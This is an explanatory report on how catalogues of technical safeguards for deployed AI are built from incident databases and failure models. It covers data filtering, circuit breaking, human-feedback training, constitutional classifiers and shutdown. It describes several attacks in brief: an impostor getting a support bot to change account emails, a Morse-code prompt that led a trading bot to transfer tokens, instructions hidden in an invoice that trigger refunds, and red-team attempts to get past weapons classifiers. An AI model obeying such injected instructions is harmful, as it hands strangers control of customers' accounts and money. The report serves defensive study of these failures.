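# Technical safeguards for deployed AI systems: how catalogues are built from incident records and failure models

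## Safeguards, incidents and failure models

A technical safeguard for an AI system is a measure built into the model, its software or its operating environment that prevents, detects, contains or reverses a failure. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from printing credit card numbers and a switch that takes the chatbot offline. Several research groups have tried to catalogue such measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen published frameworks and found that they overlap, leave gaps and use the same words for different things.

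Safeguards protect a deployed AI system, meaning an AI model in real use together with the software, permissions and people around it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written for a public archive of harms that involve AI, similarly counts interfaces, tools, data, operators and workflows as parts of the system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, uses a narrower definition that excludes operators. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The wider boundary suits a list of safeguards better, because many useful measures apply to parts of the system other than the model.

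### Where a safeguard can sit

A chatbot on an online shop's help page might answer questions about orders, issue refunds and change the email address on a customer's account. A stranger could pose as a customer and ask for a new email address on that customer's account. If the chatbot complies, the stranger can reset the password and take over the account. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a similar case from May 2026, in which a Meta support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts.

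The earliest place to intervene is the training data. The model's developer can add examples of the assistant turning away impostors, and can remove private customer details from old transcripts so that the model never learns them. A shop that rents its model from a supplier usually takes no part in this. The developer can next train the model itself to decline suspicious requests. This training makes a bad reply less likely, but a patient stranger may still find a wording that works.

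The shop can put checks around the model. An input check is a separate program that screens each message before it reaches the model. An output check screens each reply before the customer sees it and can block one that contains somebody else's address.

The shop can instead use permissions, configuring its account software so that the chatbot can read an order but can't change an email address, or can change it only after the customer enters a code sent to the old address. Even if the stranger completely fools the model, the address stays the same.

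Monitoring is meant to catch problems that other safeguards have missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at AI providers: fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones recheck flagged conversations, and periodic log reviews pick up patterns that the real-time checks missed. In the shop's case, an alert could go off at the thirtieth change of address in an hour. But monitoring has large gaps. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services cited in the paper, people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

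The last safeguards are shutdown and rollback. Staff need to be able to take the chatbot offline or return to an earlier version of it, and they need a log complete enough to restore the old email addresses. Rollback also has limits, since the thief still knows what was in the account after the address is restored. A careful operator would use several of these measures together so that one can stop what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth.

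### Safeguards and other mitigations

Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a ...". This is broad enough to include almost anything helpful, such as an output filter, a whistleblower policy or a law. Technical safeguards are the mitigations built into the system itself. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can test after every update whether a safeguard still works, whereas testing a policy requires watching what people do.

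Some measures seem to be both technical and organisational. Suppose the chatbot can propose a refund of any size, but a member of staff has to approve any refund above $200 before the money moves. Saeri and colleagues place human oversight mechanisms under governance, and the reviewer's judgement is an organisational mitigation. But the payment software also holds the refund until the reviewer approves it, and that hold is a technical safeguard. If the reviewer approves four hundred refunds a day without reading them, the hold works as designed but does not stop any of them. A catalogue should therefore list the hold and note that its value depends on an attentive reviewer.

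An access policy that software enforces can be divided in the same way. The rule "Only verified customers may change account details" in a staff handbook is a mitigation, while the check for a verified login that the account software runs before each change is a technical safeguard. Saeri and colleagues put both under operational processes, in a category called access management that covers "operational policies and verification systems". This grouping is reasonable for a survey of all possible responses to AI risk, but too coarse for a list of technical measures.

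A rough test that settles most such cases is whether anything would still block the action if the handbook and the staff were gone. The large refund would stay on hold and the login check would still run, so both pass. Passing doesn't show that the rule is a good one, because software enforces bad access rules just as reliably.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

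An incident in the AI Incident Database is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not judge every factual claim. Atherton and McGregor give a but-for test for "implicated", which excludes an event if the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission.

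The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that has caused no such harm but "could plausibly lead" to it is an AI hazard.

On 26 August 2025 a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of it. Zoox described the turn in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, and recalled 332 vehicles. Nobody reported a collision. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1539* (2026), but under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke.

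Small differences in circumstance can decide which definitions an event meets. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out as a train approached. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* (2026) mentions no collision or injury. In November another Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego and reportedly backed through a lowered crossing gate, bending it, according to an entry under the AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems*. For anyone designing safeguards, the two events are nearly the same failure, but the bent gate counts as property damage, so the San Diego event meets both definitions and the Phoenix event meets only the first.

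Atherton and McGregor accept a near miss into the AI Incident Database only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually does not, because the safeguard was built in. The rule keeps the archive from filling up with non-events, but it also leaves the archive with few cases in which a technical safeguard worked. A researcher who wants to know which safeguards succeed will mostly find ones that failed or were missing. It is also often hard to tell from the sources whether an event was a harm or a near miss. In an early set of labels for 100 entries in the database, 41 were cases of harm and 15 were near misses, and the labellers could not tell for the other 44.

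### The public collections

Most of the incident records used in work on safeguards come from three open collections. An incident record describes an incident, usually based on press reports and sometimes on the developer's own investigation.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with it. They look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. They group reports about the same event under one incident number. The archive began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* by its director, McGregor (2026). Incident numbers had passed 1,850 by late 2026, but the database probably contains slightly fewer incidents because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

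The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of how often harm occurs. Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton had come across reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press for more. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* involves much less human reading. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article individually, and the event's label changes if most of its articles get a different one. A process for public submissions is still in development. In early December 2026 the monitor held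 about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

That is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but the two figures count different things. The monitor's hazards include speeches and warnings. Entries for 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes, neither of which involves a system that failed. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are also likely to get a separate entry. The automatic labels do not always follow the definition. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) labels a Waymo's near miss with a toddler in a crosswalk a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) includes an automated explanation that classes Waymos' illegal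 passing of school buses as an incident, although it notes that no injuries had occurred. Anyone who uses the monitor to find failures will have to read the entries and not just count the labels.

The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which describes itself as an independent, open, public interest initiative. It takes public submissions, and its definition of an incident includes events that potentially cause harm. It also covers controversies, and automation that few people would call AI. An undated description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* gives more than 1,000 entries, which can be treated only as a minimum.

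All three depend heavily on what becomes public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, media-based collections like the first two probably hold a small fraction of all incidents. Legal duties to report serious incidents may make more records available, but a shop that fixes its chatbot without announcing the problem will usually leave no public record.

### What a failure model adds

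Incident records also contain only what has already happened, a limit that better reporting would not fix. In May 2026, according to Atherton, an X user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. A team working from this record alone might add a filter only for Morse code.

A failure model is a general account of how failures arise, and even a crude one can predict failures that nobody has yet tried to cause. If a language model receives its operator's instructions and other people's text through the same channel, and cannot reliably tell them apart, then any text that reaches it may steer it, whatever the encoding, and a stranger may be able to trigger any action it has permission to take. For the shop, this account predicts a failure mode (a particular way the system can go wrong) in which an instruction hidden in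 an attached invoice triggers a refund. It also favours a different safeguard, a cap on what the bot can transfer without confirmation, because a cap limits the loss from instructions in Morse code and in encodings that nobody has thought of yet.

Incident records can miss even weaknesses that researchers have published. The AI Incident Database normally excludes benchmark failures and proof-of-concept attacks that harmed nobody. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, report that a backlog of such material built up in the review queue because an incident must by definition involve an event. The database now records harms that have not yet occurred or become known separately, as "issues".

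Failure models can produce long lists of failures that never occur, they give no frequencies, and a wrong assumption leaves a gap that the people using the model will not notice. For example, the crude model above does not predict that a chatbot will invent a refund policy with no attacker present. A record of such an incident would reveal that gap. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between categories of anticipated risk and records of actual incidents among the field's open problems. Engineers in older industries have formal methods, known as hazard analysis, for deriving failures from a description of a system, but the results also depend on how accurately it describes the system.

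### Catalogues, taxonomies and three ways to build them

A catalogue lists safeguards in any order, while a taxonomy defines categories and rules for assigning items to them. Saeri and colleagues produced both for mitigations in general: a database of 831 items and a taxonomy of four categories and 23 subcategories. Sixteen items did not fit any category, which shows where the categories are too narrow. An unsorted list would not have revealed these gaps.

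The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three ways of classifying the same collection of incidents, each of which remains the responsibility of the people and organisations who contributed it. One sorts incidents by the harm done, another by the technical factors that produced them, and the third by risk domain and by who or what caused the harm, with what intent and when. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The taxonomies classify incidents and risks, so a reader looking for safeguards still has to work out which ones address each category.

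Researchers have built catalogues of safeguards in three ways. Some start from incident records and ask what went wrong in each case and what would have prevented it. The causes are often hard to establish. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) points out that outsiders see a system's behaviour and have to guess at what produced it. Others start from a failure model and derive measures that would block each predicted failure. A third group collects measures that people have already proposed, as Saeri and colleagues did from thirteen frameworks. Collecting is the quickest way to produce a long list, but each item is included because somebody recommended it, and it may never have been tested against a real failure.

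## David Manheim's initial list of technical measures

In 2023 David Manheim, a risk researcher at the Israeli organisation ALTER, posted *Brief thoughts on data reporting and response for AI risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The short essay is about what AI companies could learn from nuclear power and aviation, and most of it concerns reporting, audits and the analysis of accidents. One sentence lists four technical measures against known failures of language models: developers can remove the training data behind a failure, edit the model, train it on human feedback, or have the interface detect and reject dangerous queries. Manheim later adds automatic shutdown.

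### The argument for making a list

Manheim begins by complaining that companies, by default, fix problems narrowly, doing just enough to make them go away. Root cause analysis, a family of techniques for tracing a failure to its origins, goes deeper, but it works only on accidents that somebody has identified. That is good enough in most industries, because the same types of accident tend to recur. Where technology changes very fast, he argues, past accidents reveal only some of the risks.

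Other work supports this premise. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that new uses and new attack strategies will produce new kinds of incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that a model's capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after deployment. Both still recommend more incident reporting.

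Manheim gives two reasons why studying failures helps even when the next ones will be different. First, theoretical models predict some failure modes that have not yet occurred, and developers can prepare for those too. Second, some measures address both present and future failures, so making a model much more robust against known failures may also protect it against newer ones. Much of the argument depends on the second reason, because if every new failure needed its own remedy, a list drawn up today would go out of date as fast as the incident records do.

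In a high-reliability program, he writes, a good response to a bug is to fix it where it occurred, catch the error if it happens again, check inputs so that the situation does not arise, rewrite the code to rule out the whole class of error, and make the program fail gracefully if an error that should be impossible still occurs. Any one of these would prevent the original fault, but doing all of them probably also catches similar faults that nobody has found. Each extra measure probably adds less than the one before, but it can still help because failures have varied causes. He therefore concludes that an initial list is worth proposing, provided that people research it further.

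The comparison with software is the weakest part of the argument. A programmer can read and test a repaired function, but a developer who retrains a model changes billions of parameters at once and can only sample the resulting behaviour. A remedy for one failure may therefore make another more likely without the developer noticing. Developers need to test each combination of measures to see whether the benefits add up.

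Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had asked for a similar list on the forum before Manheim did. It invited readers to suggest layers of defence against catastrophic AI failures, meaning accidents or unintended uses that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It wanted a very long list and encouraged speculative ideas. One reader offered four broad conditions, among them running the system somewhere it physically can't do harm. Another suggested mostly rules and institutions, such as regulators, whistleblowing schemes, security clearances and legal liability. A third proposed thermite on a timer, as well as an isolated machine for the AI, with a second computer to check every message it sends and shut it down if anything looks odd.

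That reader's more practical ideas included a hard-coded limit to keep a robot arm within its safe range. The sample code should take the smaller of the AI's output and the maximum angle, but it takes the larger, so it would never hold the arm below the maximum. The mistake matters little in a forum comment, but it shows that a measure that looks sensible on a list can still fail when someone builds it.

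### Removing training data

A model that was never trained on a subject can repeat little about it, whatever a user types. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless enough for research. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched their training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then check the rest and keep those it labelled harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

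The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. They tested the models with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on it, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version. Their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

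The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject matter when the researchers trained them on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had lasted less than a tenth as long. The team acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still a modest amount of training, about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They suspect that a malicious actor would find it harder to get good text to train on, because the creators of the test and its documents had reported spending over $200,000 on them.

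Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. However, it has to be done before training, so a developer who wants to use it after an incident has to train a new model. It can improve the next version but won't help in an emergency.

Two other experiments suggest how much the results vary. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin over random guessing shrank by 33%, which is useful but leaves two-thirds of the margin in place. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole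 documents. This reduced the unwanted capability just as much, with less damage to the others. Their largest filtered models showed a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning roughly that they handled medicine like ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because deployed models are usually much larger than experimental ones.

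Developers who are short of data may still be reluctant to filter it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power, models learned best from unfiltered text. But it studied quality filters, which usually remove much more text than a filter for one dangerous topic.

Filtering seems to suit some failures much better than others. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes less robust against manipulation than models trained on unfiltered data. The team tentatively suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model may need to learn about in order to avoid. Another forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*,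 describes an attempt to change a model's behaviour by scoring 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their likely contribution to it, removing the highest-scoring ones and retraining.

The results on toxic text also count against the assumption that each added measure helps, since safety training worked better alone than combined with filtering. A catalogue entry for data removal should therefore name the failures it suits. It would not help an online shop whose chatbot invents refund policies, because the shop would not find any documents that taught the chatbot to do so.

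### Editing the model

A developer can also try to remove what Manheim calls "problematic facts, concepts, or modes of reasoning" from a finished model. A narrow edit might change the few weights that link a customer's name to an address. Removing a whole subject, which researchers usually call unlearning, is harder.

*Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Circuit breaking adds small trainable components at several layers, six in this experiment, and trains them to leave the activations unchanged on harmless text but turn them at right angles to their original direction on text about the unwanted subject. This turn is meant to scramble the information the model would have used to answer. The developer needs only two collections of text and a short round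 of training.

At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the harder version. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a company might innocently adapt a model to its own documents. The effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while filtering remained as effective as before. Any operator who relies on this kind of edit should therefore repeat the safety tests after every update, even one unrelated to safety.

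Circuit breaking worked better than filtering in an open-book test. The team had a language model write questions from 1,000 scientific abstracts, then gave the models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could read the abstract, while the models with circuit breaking mostly could not use it. Combining the two measures protected against more kinds of test than either alone, but no combination withstood all of them.

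The open-book result can also be useful to a company that controls access to its model. The company could filter the training data, then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers and give everyone else the model without it.

### Training on human feedback

The third measure on Manheim's list changes which replies a model prefers to give. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

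E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply from the model in training (π), and E is the average over many prompts and replies. The second term is a penalty, in which KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's choice of replies has moved from that of the original model (π₀), and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain reply, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that reply is about 0.46 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to the ones people judged. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

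Manheim suggests using this method either to reward better responses or to penalise a class of failure. For the shop, reviewers could give a low score to every reply in which the chatbot promises a refund that the written policy does not allow.

The ideal solution gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a reply's original probability can rise or fall but never reaches zero unless it started there. With β at 0.1, a reply that scores one point below another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. That may be enough for everyday failures, but the model still contains whatever it would need to produce the reply. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes the same point in a footnote, describing human feedback as steering a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability.

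Later evidence is consistent with this. Safety fine-tuning is the wider group of methods that includes training on human feedback. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, calls it a core component of modern language models and credits it with much of their visible safety behaviour. The review also calls the results fragile, because the training often acts as a wrapper around capabilities that remain in place. According to *Deep Ignorance*, existing methods of this kind have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, while the filtered models withstood 10,000.

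How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, but a customer typing into the shop's help page can't, so the main question there is how well the trained preferences hold up against unusual wording. The method is also expensive and difficult for small operators because it requires large datasets, a lot of computing power and access to the model's training process.

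### Screening queries and replies

Manheim's fourth measure is to have the interface, rather than the model, detect and reject queries that might be dangerous. The best-documented example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language description of what content the system should permit and block. They used it to generate many artificial examples, then trained one classifier on these to screen prompts and another to screen replies as the model writes them. The method suits incident response because the developer can respond to a new kind of misuse by amending the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without changing the model.

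The first version added 23% to the compute required and refused 0.38% of real users' queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt it in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because some replies look harmless on their own. This was more robust but used 50% more compute.

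Next they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of the better one. It screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. Since a flag at this stage only leads to a second check, the first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone.

In the last step, they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that converts activations the guarded model already computes into a probability of harm. The training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The two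 tend to make different mistakes, so together they did better than a pair of ordinary classifiers.

To test each version, the team paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

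| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, better classifier second | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

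The reduction in computation is the clearest gain. The improvement in the refusal rate is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but their own reconstruction of the last generation refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Even so, 0.05% is only 500 refusals per million queries, and some of those are presumably correct.

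The figures for robustness rest on very few events. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. They would have found about four at the previous generation's rate, and about two at the rate of the version just before the final one. Finding only one is a good result, but it isn't enough to establish that the final version is more robust than its predecessor, particularly as the versions guarded different models and the team changed the questions and the payments along the way. No method got past the final system on all eight questions, whereas expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that did so for the previous version, with substantial effort.

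These classifiers also cover only weapons, so the shop would need its own constitution, with rules about refunds and other people's addresses. It could build an external classifier from that constitution, but adding the probe that let the final version use so little compute requires access to the model's activations.

### Shutdown and smaller corrections

Manheim lists automatic shutdown among his "sociotechnical" responses, alongside user screening and emergency drills, but it is a technical safeguard in this report's sense because it triggers without human action. He calls it a reasonable first step for certain detected events. In extreme cases, he would keep the system offline until its operators have analysed the failure and run new robustness checks, rather than patch it while it runs.

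*Deployment corrections* describes options between leaving a deployed model unchanged and shutting it down. Its five categories are limits on particular users, on how often people can use the model, on its features, and on what people may use it for, plus shutdown itself. A developer can combine them. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour, which makes a new type of autonomous agent practical. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later when other protections are in place.

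Joe O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where failures unfold quickly or where a company has committed to a threshold in advance. They recommend manual triggers for cases that monitoring misses or that need careful thought. An automatic trigger also needs a threshold that tolerates false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, as Anthropic's did. A rule that shut the service down at the first flag would close it within minutes every day. A workable rule would respond to a sudden rise in flags or to a single event serious enough by itself, such as a change to hundreds of customer accounts.

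Shutting down a model has drawbacks even when the problem is real. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had existed long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Turning off a widely used model could break the products built on it, with serious consequences in some industries, and would send customers to competitors. The paper therefore advises developers to arrange fallbacks in advance and to state in their contracts that the model may be restricted.

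All of this is a proposal based on practice in cybersecurity, and *Deployment corrections* reports no trial of it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) provides some support from medicine, where it reports that incident reporting works best when combined with standard corrective actions. The proposal applies only to models that stay under the developer's control, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Filtering the training data is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

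### Systems that act through tools

The four measures in Manheim's sentence concern a model's knowledge and the text it produces. They barely cover agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or issuing refunds. An instruction to refund order 4417 contains no dangerous knowledge, so a classifier for dangerous text would let it through. Whether the refund is harmful depends on who asked for it and whether the order exists, information held in the shop's records. Human feedback could make the model more cautious about refunds in general, but it would not supply the information needed to judge this one.

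Tools can also undo measures that work well in a chatbot. The open-book test suggests that a filtered model with a search engine can look up some of the knowledge its developer removed. However, a person could use the same search engine without the model.

*Deployment corrections* comes closer to what agents need. Its feature limits include stopping a model from carrying out tasks or setting itself new sub-goals, and its use limits include blocking web browsing and calls to other software. The paper presents these mainly as responses to problems, but an operator could apply them from the first day by giving an agent narrow permissions and isolating it from anything it does not need. Some of the replies to Rethink Priorities had already suggested similar measures, including the limit on the robot arm, which restricts its movement regardless of the AI's output.

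## The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy: inferring technical causes from press reports

Before a developer can remove the training data behind a failure, as Manheim suggests, someone has to establish that the data caused it. Outsiders rarely can, because press reports usually contain very little about the software. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) sets out a way to infer the likely technical cause from such reports. "Open source" in the title means publicly known. The paper's taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), is one of three that the AI Incident Database hosts.

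### Three linked sets of labels

Goal labels describe what the system was for, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". Method labels describe how its developers built it, such as "Transformer Neural Network" or "Collaborative Filtering", which recommends things that similar users liked. Failure-cause labels give technical reasons for the harm, such as "Concept Drift", where the world changes after training so that what the model learned no longer holds, or "Distributional Bias", where the training data represents some cases better than others.

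Each label has a name of one to three words and a definition of up to about 30 words. Pittaras and McGregor keep the labels general so that each can apply to many incidents, preferring "Clustering" to "K-Means Clustering", for example. Annotators add a new label when no existing one fits.

Annotators can nearly always identify a system's goal from news stories and can often make a fair guess at its method, but they can seldom establish the cause of the failure. They therefore start with the goal and use it to narrow down the possible methods and causes.

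### From a news story to a cause

An annotator reads the reports on an incident and assigns the goal. The next step is to search the database for past incidents with the same goal and see which methods other annotators assigned to them. The annotator then gathers what experts know about systems of this kind and infers the likely method. Pittaras and McGregor write this step as

M | I, G, M_H, T

meaning the method M, given the incident reports I, the goal G, the methods M_H in similar past incidents, and technical knowledge T. A second search adds past incidents that share the method. Finally the annotator infers the failure cause from the reports, the goal, the method, the causes assigned to similar incidents, and expert knowledge.

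For every label, the annotator selects supporting passages from the reports, explains the reasoning in a comment, and marks the label "known" or "potential". "Known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does. The marks record the annotator's confidence, so a label can be "known" without confirmation from the developer.

Researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise first applied the method to 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, and marked 48.68% of the labels as known and the rest as potential. The overall share probably makes the causes look more certain than they are, because it includes the goals. The averages imply about 304 labels, including 49 goals, with about 148 labels marked as known. If the annotators marked every goal as known, they marked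 only about 99 of the 255 method and failure labels (39%) as known.

Annotation has continued since then. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, about a quarter of the just over 750 then in the database. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed the most common labels in July 2026 but gave no newer total of labelled incidents. According to Atherton, incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of that month, so those 188 would be about 12% of the collection.

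The work seems manageable. Pittaras and McGregor estimate 20 to 30 minutes for an incident that needs new labels and three to five minutes for one that doesn't. If none of the remaining 1,430 or so incidents needed new labels, one person could label them in about 70 to 120 hours. If they all did, the work would take about 480 to 715 hours. A separate project, the AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to classify incidents from the same database under other taxonomies because its team decided that human review was becoming impractical. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that the models sometimes invent details, which is a serious fault in a method that depends on close reading of reports that contain little information.

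### Incident 72

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their procedure with an arrest in the West Bank in October 2017. A Palestinian construction worker had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Officers who relied on the translation arrested him. The bulldozer especially worried them, according to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*, because attackers had used such vehicles before. They questioned him for several hours before realising their mistake. Facebook apologised, but GMF has no label for that response.

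Even these facts come from few sources. According to Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him. Most of the other details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

The goal was easy to identify as "Translation". A search for that goal brought up two past incidents: Google Translate had paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and a popular Chinese app had translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur. (The same search today would probably also find AI Incident Database's *Incident 414*, in which Facebook gave a vulgar English translation of the Chinese president's name.)

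For the method, Pittaras and McGregor could draw on a news report that Facebook had switched to neural machine translation that August. They chose "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" (learning what words mean from the contexts in which they appear). For the cause, they chose "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data". They based these on experts' knowledge of biased models and of languages with little training data, and on a passage in one report about how Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine.

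These are reasonable guesses, but the passage about dialects concerns Arabic in general, and none of the reports attributes this error to a shortage of dialect text. The only technical explanation in the press was a remark in Haaretz about an "English transliteration". It made so little sense that *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suspected "a human misunderstanding of the computer misunderstanding".

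### Candidate safeguards

Pittaras and McGregor identify causes but leave the choice of safeguards to others. The safeguards suggested here for incident 72 are therefore this report's own illustration, and nobody has tested them on the case.

If the cause was limited training data, Facebook could collect more Arabic text with reliable Hebrew translations and retrain the model. Until then, it could hide translations of text that differs too much from the training data, or attach a warning to them. If the cause was distributional bias, Facebook would need to balance formal and colloquial Arabic better and test each dialect before every release, because the average score can be high even when results are poor on a dialect that makes up little of the test set.

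However, readers of the Language Log post, several of whom knew Arabic, proposed other causes. The caption was a single word, literally "may He make them spend the morning", which seems to be short for a longer colloquial greeting. One reader suspected the word was too informal to have appeared in the training text, which fits the GMF labels. The other explanations would favour different safeguards.

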